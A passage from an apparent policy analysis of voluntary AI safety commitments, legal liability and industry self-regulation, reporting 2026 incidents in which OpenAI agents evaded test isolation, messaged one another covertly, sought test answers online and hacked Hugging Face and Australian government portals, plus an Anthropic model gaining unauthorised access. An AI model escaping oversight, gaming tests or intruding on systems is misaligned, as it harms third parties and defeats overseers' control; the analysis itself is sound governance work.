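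This route has become more important because Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. Investors who buy those shares in the offering can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The November statement about the AI research threshold is in that document, so it carries a legal risk that the same words on the company's website might not.

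But securities law only requires the company to be accurate. If Anthropic truthfully told investors that it had crossed a dangerous threshold and would carry on, investors would have little basis for a claim. Any damages would go to shareholders for their losses, and a foreign hospital that an AI system had knocked offline would receive nothing.

### Contracts and private lawsuits

A court would probably not treat the White House accord as a contract, even though both sides signed it. Under American law a contract normally needs an exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing in return. Calling the pledge voluntary also suggests that nobody meant to create a legal obligation. The frameworks are even less like contracts, because they are statements to the public that the companies may revise.

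A customer with enough bargaining power could make a promise binding by writing it into a purchase contract. A defence ministry or a large bank might insist that its supplier follow the April version of a framework for the whole term of the contract. If the supplier then dropped a test that version required, the customer could sue or cancel. But the terms would normally protect only the customer, so a neighbouring state could not invoke them. The seabed chamber had a similar difficulty with sponsorship contracts, which outsiders could not enforce and could not always read.

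Victims can sue without a contract. Duball reports one such case, a class action against OpenAI in a California court over a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The plaintiffs rely on the state's law against computer intrusion, and argue that OpenAI cannot defend itself on the grounds that the AI system acted autonomously. Their case doesn't depend on OpenAI's published framework or any other voluntary promise.

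A framework might still help a plaintiff suing a developer for negligence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided with working radios. Most tugs did not carry them, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer that skipped a precaution listed in its own framework would be in a worse position than the tug owners, so a detailed framework gives plaintiffs more evidence than a vague one.

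Lawsuits have limits, especially for harm abroad. They mostly come after the damage, and the plaintiff has to trace that damage to a particular company's model. Foreign victims may also have trouble getting an American court to hear their claims. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide subsidiary's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American courts sent the victims' claims to India. Victims of an escaped AI system would have a better argument for suing in the United States, because the developer would have built the model there. Even if they won, the company could not pay damages that exceeded its assets and insurance.

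Developers do worry about liability. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", citing uncertainty about which laws apply. That uncertainty may make a company more careful, but it does very little to help the company decide which precautions to take.

### Reputation

Reputational pressure can push companies to keep promises that no court would enforce. Thesis9 makes this argument about the Dumfries House Principles. If a company that welcomed them later built a system that gave people no way to appeal to a human, journalists and campaigners could point out the inconsistency, and customers or employees might leave. This pressure works across borders and even when the promise is vague.

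Public pressure works only if people find out about a broken promise. A chatbot that insults its users will quickly make the news. But if a developer shortens a safety test on a model that it uses only inside the company, perhaps a dozen employees will know, and they may have signed confidentiality agreements. The external audits under the White House accord could expose such a lapse, but the accord lets the company keep the auditor's report private.

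## Have developers kept their promises?

Researchers have been checking on developers since the first White House pledge in 2023. The largest companies have published most of the documents they promised. It is much harder to find out what they do with models they never release, and the most serious known failure involved one of those models.

### Scores for the 2023 White House pledge

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They scored all sixteen signatories, including Apple, which joined a year late. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. A company earned a point if documents it had made public by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations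 of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
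| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

Model weights are the files that contain a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without its developer. The commitment to protect them has the lowest average score, whether that average is 23% or the 17% given in the paper's abstract. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the companies with no points in the introduction but has full marks in the results table.

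Two of the lowest-scoring indicators matter most for loss of control. Companies pledged to test for a list of dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had documented tests covering the whole list. They were also the only companies with public evidence of giving the government information that they did not give everyone else.

### What these scores cannot show

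A zero in this study does not prove that a company broke its promise. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it.

A high score does not prove good conduct either. The watermarking score reached 92% partly because half the companies made no audio or image models and earned the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when a company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for example, earned the point on protecting children for its work with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides some abuse from detection.

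The study also has no baseline, so it can't show whether the pledge changed what companies did. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but they would probably have done that anyway because it helps sell the models.

The average result may be the most useful one for a government. Seventeen months after the first companies signed, a reader could confirm, on average, only about half of a signatory's promises from its public documents. Officials could ask for more information privately, but few companies had published any arrangement for sharing it with governments.

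### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. A month later METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, listed twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Ten came from the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The list included none from the other six signatories, such as IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu.

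xAI only just qualified. It published a draft that applied to future models, promised a final version within three months, missed that date and finished in August 2025.

A company with a framework could still be slow to report on a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, but the company said it was meeting its commitments.

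The frameworks themselves have scored poorly. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting all the best practices already in the twelve documents. Companies had therefore left out precautions that a competitor had already written down, which makes it harder for a state to argue that nobody knew what else to require.

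In December 2025, a panel of experts convened by the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on their wider conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got more than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from AI that exceeds human abilities. Although the institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, the panel's ranking is close to the one that Wang and colleagues reached by a different method.

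By 2026, METR had also documented dozens of cases, across all the major AI companies, in which AI agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions, according to The Decoder's account of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent investigators examine the worst of them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers regard this as the first real-world case of loss of control.

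OpenAI gives its fullest account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), from late August. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit security weaknesses, and ran them without some of its usual safeguards so that it could see their full ability. Each agent was an instance of a model with its own task, and OpenAI meant each one to work alone and without internet access. The agents found a way to leave messages for one another, got online and searched for the answers to the test. Some broke into Hugging Face while looking for those answers, though nobody had told them to attack it.

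OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. But the people who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not understand the significance of either. They closed some of the gaps, cleared the messages and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July.

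By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion, reported it to the police and told the public, all without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day.

The agents obtained a limited amount of private data and many passwords and keys. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the agents had also used accounts on four other companies' services. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated separately. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

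### Which promises applied?

It is hard to identify a specific promise that OpenAI broke. It had pledged in 2023 to test its models' hacking abilities, and the models escaped during such testing. Its 2025 framework required safeguards before OpenAI deployed a model with a high level of hacking ability, but required them during development only at the next level, Critical. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The framework also had no threshold for a model that evades control.

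The Seoul commitments come closest, because signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the commitment to do this before and during training applies only "as appropriate", and OpenAI could say its tests were part of that assessment.

OpenAI already had a precaution that would probably have helped. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and most coding agents its staff used, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI now thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since the company improved the monitors while studying the incident. Even so, a company could keep nearly all its written promises and still leave its most dangerous experiments without a precaution it used elsewhere.

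OpenAI was not required to disclose the incident, either. Booth reports that laws in California and New York require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, said the version legislators first passed would have covered this incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the change.

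### The warnings from staff

Two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). In emails that the newspaper saw, they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company took no extra security measures.

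OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and recognises that it must improve faster. His reply appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

There is good evidence that staff gave the warning, because reporters read the emails. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word, but it fits OpenAI's admission that its monitors were not running on these tests. The two accounts differ mainly over the cause. OpenAI says the information failed to reach the right people, whereas the employees say executives had it and put the release date first. If the employees are right, the problem is much worse for a government that relies on promises, because clearer reporting lines would not fix it. The AI critic Gary Marcus expects the story to be the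 first exhibit in any lawsuit over the agents' attacks (Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

In a related dispute that remains open, three people whom OpenAI fired say the company punished them for speaking up about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). Whoever is right, the case may make other staff more cautious about raising concerns. Outsiders would know much less about it if nobody had spoken to reporters.

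### Australia and the German website

More cases emerged in September. In a letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited researchers who had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The agents had apparently used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers believed that OpenAI knew of this by June and cut off the agents' access, but the company had not disclosed it.

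Later that month Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that in June OpenAI agents had broken into a government portal for data on Medicare, the public health system. CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agents did not reach anyone's medical records. But officials did not hear about the breaches until almost three months after they happened (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026). OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have told the government sooner. On 2 October it disclosed a break-in at a second Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

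The Australian case may matter more for the prevention duty than the Hugging Face case. An AI system that a company built in one state entered another state's government computers without permission, and the second state did not know for almost three months.

Blumenthal sent OpenAI questions to answer by 24 September and promoted his bill to require independent audits. President Trump responded with another voluntary commitment, the White House accord, which he and the companies signed on 29 September.

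### Where developers have held back

Developers have also kept promises that required them to delay their own work. In August OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face attack, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI had promised in its framework to pause development at that level. According to Fortune (2026), it paused some of its work, the first time it had done so on safety grounds. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

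The pause is good evidence that a framework can influence what a company does, since OpenAI applied its own threshold and accepted the delay. But the pause was only partial, as smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. OpenAI also decided for itself when its new safeguards were good enough, and it was already rewriting the framework that had called for the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

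OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after the August announcement. Blumenthal objected that OpenAI itself had called the model "less monitorable" than its predecessor. It was strange to release such a model so soon after an incident that monitoring might have prevented, though OpenAI by then required monitoring for more of its internal work.

Later in September, the company went further, pausing training of its most advanced model and cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was available by November.

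OpenAI also suspended internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods after it showed unwanted behaviour, then restored access under closer monitoring. It described this behaviour the day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Since July it has kept a public log of harm to outsiders, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. No law that Booth describes would have required most of the log's entries.

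Anthropic restricts access to some of its strongest technology. In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, a version of the same model meant for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Restricting access limits misuse but does less to prevent loss of control, which can begin before any customer has access. In April Anthropic disclosed that a Mythos model in use inside the company had gained unauthorised access. According to Booth, the company found out when one of its researchers received an email from the model.

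Outside investigators have had real access at both companies and have published findings that embarrassed them, but the companies still set the terms of access. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI gave METR and Redwood data on only one week of the agents' activity.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

Anthropic's main promise is to publish its assessment of the risk, so the promise's value depends heavily on whether the assessment is right. Anthropic let METR examine internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's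 August risk report had understated this acceleration.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI doubles the pace of progress, so the August report underestimated what the threshold measures. METR did not find that the company had deliberately misled anyone, and accelerating progress is easy to underestimate. But a government relying on the August report would have thought it had more time than it did.

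Anthropic had given METR the access that made the criticism possible, and it declared its threshold met five days after METR published. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers speed up. That reason is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR's judgement on the central question, which a regulator with a legal right to see the evidence would not have to do.

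### Doubts about the newest models

Doubts among staff have spread beyond a few people at OpenAI. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. According to Axios, both companies have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

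"Many" is imprecise, and employees who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, the companies' replies support the general picture. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

Anthropic is right about that, so keeping a model internal, a common sign of restraint, is less reassuring. Employees were debating whether to do this with future frontier models. The Hugging Face attack came mainly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so such a decision would not prove that voluntary commitments work, though a government could easily take it that way.

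### What governments now know

In Corfu Channel, the judges had to infer what Albania knew from its lookouts and from a test that experts ran with an unlit boat. An injured state would find it much easier to prove what a government knew about AI in December 2026, because the developers have published most of that information.

Any government with frontier developers on its territory now has notice that their models can break out of tests and enter other organisations' computers without being instructed to. It also knows that a developer may miss this for weeks, and that a foreign victim may not hear of it for months. It knows from OpenAI's August account that the company had not taken at least one practical precaution available to it, monitoring internal tests. The United States has the clearest notice, since OpenAI is an American company and a senator put much of this in writing.

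The record gives a claimant only partial support. The known harm consists of stolen data and intrusions, for which the prevention duty has the weakest support. OpenAI also shut down the agents once it understood what was happening, so the incident does not show a permanent loss of control. A government could add that developers disclosed these incidents, paused work and tightened their safeguards without being legally required to.

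That defence would be stronger if the government had checked it. The ICJ expects a diligent state to seek out the information it needs, and the gaps are now easy to identify. They include the weeks of agent activity that the outside investigators reportedly could not examine, the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and the internal models described to Axios by worried employees.

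## Is self-regulation faster and better informed than law?

A government might reply that developers are better placed than its own officials to close those gaps. Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies know more about frontier AI than any ministry and can change their rules faster than any parliament can change the law. If they are right, a state could defend relying on companies as the most effective means it had, which is a better defence than saying it was free to choose its means.

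### The case for industry rules

Developers see a new model before anyone else. If it learns to hide its reasoning or break into computers, they can study the problem for months before the public hears of the model. They also employ many of the people who know how to test for such behaviour, and own the computers that large tests need. President Trump relied on this argument when he presented the September accord. Duball reports that he told journalists the models are very complex and that it is hard for someone to come and get into them.

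The argument from speed dates back to at least 2023, when the first companies made their White House pledges. The Center for Data Innovation welcomed the pledges in *Starting with Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023) because a government can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. The think tank had a point. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, the proposal had no rules aimed at general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI, by contrast, extended monitoring to more of its internal work within about six weeks of learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

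House Speaker Mike Johnson went further, saying that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in a House task force report that was less than two years old. But according to Duball, he also blamed an "elusive" consensus, which is a political problem that has little to do with how fast AI advances.

Supporters also worry about writing immature science into law. Researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model could escape control, so legislators have used cruder measures. The EU's act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That made sense when a model's abilities depended mostly on the computing power used to train it. Developers have since made large gains by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which the threshold largely misses. A company could replace a bad measure within a month,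 but the act partly deals with this problem by letting the Commission change the threshold without a new statute.

Regulating too early could slow safety improvements. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the accord to the Associated Press, saying companies need latitude to improve both the safety and the abilities of their models (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). For example, a law that required today's monitoring method might discourage a developer from switching to a better one.

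Trump's priority was the race with China. He told the same reporters that the race would have a winner and a loser, with no second place, and promised never to stifle the technology's growth. That priority explains why his administration prefers light rules, but it offers little evidence on whether developers' rules prevent harm.

The Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that welcomed the accord, does not reject legislation altogether. Londono thought the accord left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Four days earlier, he had written in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal framework could benefit both consumers and industry if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. He objects more to having many conflicting laws than to legislation itself.

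In *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, also published by Cato, Frazier (2026) would reserve new governance for clear market failures that affect AI's adoption and research, or for cases where uncertainty about the rules holds back important development. Economists would count damage to people in other countries as a market failure, because the developer doesn't pay for it, but it isn't clear that Frazier means this kind.

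### Hassabis's standards body

The most detailed plan for using the industry's expertise comes from Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. Industry would provide most of the money, the federal government would oversee the body, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

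The body would set benchmarks, and any model scoring above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily give the body access to each frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other serious dangers, and could also cover signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, wherever its developer was based.

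Hassabis wants the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter, which answers the worry about immature science. Developers would help design the tests at first, but later the body would build its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis models his proposed body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokerage firms. FINRA relies heavily on law, although it is called a self-regulatory organisation. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join, and FINRA can fine or expel its members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, approves its rules and hears appeals. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage called Alpine Securities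 until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably does not let a private body use that power unsupervised. FINRA is therefore a co-regulator, and Hassabis's body would become one only when its tests became compulsory.

Rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's idea for an AI standards body (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The White House was also reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

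*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing a standards body in mid-September. The accord they signed two weeks later did not create one. Each company can change its own rules quickly, but agreeing on a common rule with competitors takes much longer, and only a common rule would protect the public from the least careful company.

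The plan also leaves a gap in protection against loss of control. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so a review before release would not have covered it. Hassabis would encourage developers to maintain strong internal security, but his compulsory test applies only to deployment.

### Whose interests do the rules serve?

Critics accept that developers have the expertise but doubt that they will use it for the public. One is Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, from 2013 to 2017. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a 2026 article for the Brookings Institution, he argues that someone has to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. After the accord, he objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the agreement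 lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

The accord's origins support him. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is bound by the accord only morally, came up with the idea and circulated the draft. Politico confirmed this with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials also helped shape the text (Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). A company's draft may still be good, and Zuckerberg called this one a start, but he had little reason to propose a rule that would have stopped his own company from releasing a model.

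*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points out that the same conflict of interest arises when developers report to their own internal bodies. Outside auditors reduce this problem but don't remove it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants companies to have a duty to fix what testers find. She also wants measurement standards and a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks.

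Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared independent monitoring of his company to the supervision of banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. This slightly overstates the case, since outsiders learned a good deal from METR's findings at Anthropic without any penalty. But METR could not make Anthropic publish the evidence the company redacted.

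A voluntary scheme also does not bind companies that don't join. Nadella and Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch where the accord was agreed, but Stan reports that neither Microsoft nor Amazon signed. Nadella had called Hassabis's proposal important two months earlier, so a chief executive's support for self-regulation in general is weak evidence that the company will join a particular scheme. An AI developer that ignores the accord can keep operating as before, whereas a brokerage that refused to join FINRA would have to stop dealing with the public.

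### Why each developer cuts safety

Even a well-meaning developer has to consider what its competitors will do. Hassabis wrote that developers are in an "extremely intense" commercial and geopolitical race, and that advances are outpacing their understanding of the technology. Amodei has warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", and Karpf quotes the passage with approval.

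To see how such a race works, suppose that two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep a slow and expensive set of safety tests. The table gives invented figures for their yearly profits, in billions of dollars.

| | B keeps the tests | B cuts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| A cuts the tests | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

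If only one of two competing companies cuts its tests, it releases its models earlier and takes customers from the other. If both cut them, neither gets ahead, and both end up worse off because of accidents and lost trust.

If B keeps the tests, A earns 14 by cutting them and 10 by keeping them. If B cuts them, A earns 6 by cutting and 4 by keeping. A earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore cut the tests and earn 6, although both would have earned 10 by keeping them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to keep the tests doesn't help if breaking the promise has no consequences, because every number in the table stays the same.

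Now suppose that the state fines any company that cuts its tests $5 billion a year.

| | B keeps the tests | B cuts the tests |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the tests | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 9 |
| A cuts the tests | A earns 9, B earns 4 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

With the fine, if B keeps the tests, A earns 10 by keeping them and 9 by cutting them. If B cuts the tests, A earns 4 by keeping them and 1 by cutting them. Keeping the tests is the better choice in both cases, so both companies keep them and both earn more than they did without the fine. This is one reason a company might sincerely want regulation that it would not impose on itself. OpenAI, for instance, backs a bipartisan House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht.

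If the state catches every offender, the fine has to be larger than $4 billion, the most a company can gain by cutting. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, a $5 billion fine would cost an offender $1.25 billion on average, and cutting could be profitable again. The fine would then have to exceed $16 billion to deter companies. Even a severe penalty can therefore fail to deter anyone if nobody inspects.

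The example leaves out future years. If the companies face the same choice every year, and each will cut its tests for good once the other does, cutting gains A $4 billion in the first year and costs it $4 billion in every later year. A patient company would then keep its tests even without a law. But this works only if B can see what A is doing and A cares about later years. Neither condition is safe to assume for frontier AI, because developers do much of their riskiest work in private and some think a short lead could be decisive.

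Real developers do not always behave like the ones in the table. OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 without a legal order. If customers abandoned careless companies quickly enough, cutting the tests might never be profitable. The example in the table shows how competition can defeat good intentions, but it does not prove that competition always will.

The companies could also escape the trap by agreeing to slow down. But agreements between competitors to hold back products may break antitrust law, and developers have asked for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Whether or not they are right, only the state can grant the exemption, so even this form of self-regulation would need a government to act.

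### Nuclear operators and the regulator above them

Older industries have tested these arguments. The best case for self-regulation comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other utilities to inspect each plant, usually about every two years. It grades the plant and gives the results to the utility's chief executive, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk suggested a similar arrangement for AI in September 2026, in which developers would test one another's models.

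The industry's performance improved greatly. American reactors averaged about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns each in 1980 and fewer than two in 1990. The average reactor produced 56% of its maximum possible output in 1980 and 88% in 2000, though this measures reliability more than safety. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also tightened its rules after the accident.

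INPO sometimes needed the Commission's power to shut a plant. Joseph Rees describes one such case in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of the institute. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In March 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's board for change, and the company's two most senior executives left. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

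INPO's inspectors had the expertise and found the problem, but the utility's managers could ignore them until the Commission stepped in. Most utilities were regional monopolies, an advantage AI developers lack, so a careful utility did not lose its customers to a careless one. The utilities also had reason to help one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against them all.

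### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried something similar without a comparable regulator behind the programme. In 1988, after the Bhopal disaster, the Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes on pollution, accident prevention and other matters. For its first decade or more, the programme had no compulsory outside inspections and no real penalties. Public pollution law still applied to the companies, but no public body enforced the codes.

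King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies. They used data on toxic emissions that American factories had to report by law, covering about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. After allowing for differences such as size and type of production, they found that members reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

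A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar conclusion. It examined more than 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Companies could apparently use their membership to look responsible while doing less to limit pollution.

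But the same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by about 69% between 1988 and 1993. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while routine pollution mostly harms other people.

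Of the evidence from the chemical case, this best supports relying on AI developers. An escaped model could badly damage its developer's reputation and finances, so developers have some reason to prevent an escape even without a law. But the damage abroad could far exceed the developer's own losses, and the prevention duty exists largely for harm of that kind.

### Carmakers and the carbon dioxide target

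Unlike the September accord, the European carmakers' commitment set a clear numerical target. In 1998 their association, ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars sold in the European Union to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, from about 186 grams in 1995. The European Commission accepted the promise instead of proposing a law, but said that it would legislate if the industry failed.

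By 2008 the average was about 154 grams, roughly 70% of the promised cut. The target applied to the association as a whole, and no company had its own. A maker of heavy, profitable cars could therefore leave the cuts to makers of small ones, just as developer A could leave the safety tests to B.

The EU replaced the promise with a regulation in 2009. It set an average of 130 grams by 2015, gave each manufacturer its own target, and charged up to €95 per car for every gram above that target. The industry reached 130 grams two years early and about 120 by 2015. The average had fallen by 2.5 grams a year under the voluntary agreement and fell by almost 5 a year afterwards. The recession and national car taxes probably helped, but the whole change is hard to explain without the penalties.

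However, the law relied on a laboratory test that carmakers understood better than regulators did. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that new cars emitted about 9% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and 42% more in 2015. A new car with an official figure of 120 grams in 2015 therefore emitted about 170 on the road. Much of the law's apparent success came from better test results, and the EU had to introduce a more realistic test in 2017.

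Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite this as proof that a badly informed law works poorly. It is also a reason not to let the companies with the most expertise check their own results, because the carmakers used their superior knowledge to pass the test more cheaply. AI developers could do the same with a safety test, which is why Hassabis wants the tests to be secret.

The voluntary agreement also turned out to be no faster than law. The Commission did not announce that it would legislate until 2007, nearly nine years after the carmakers made their promise, and the delay led to more warming than necessary. Frontier AI changes so quickly that a government might be unable to correct the mistake if it waited nine years to find out whether a promise had worked.

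### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

A government can have rules that are both informed by experts and enforceable. A legislature could pass a short act that requires every frontier developer to meet safety standards, lets an expert body revise those standards each quarter, and gives a public regulator the power to inspect developers and stop dangerous work. The slow process of passing an act would happen only once, because the expert body would make later changes to the standards. Developers could sit on that body and suggest tests.

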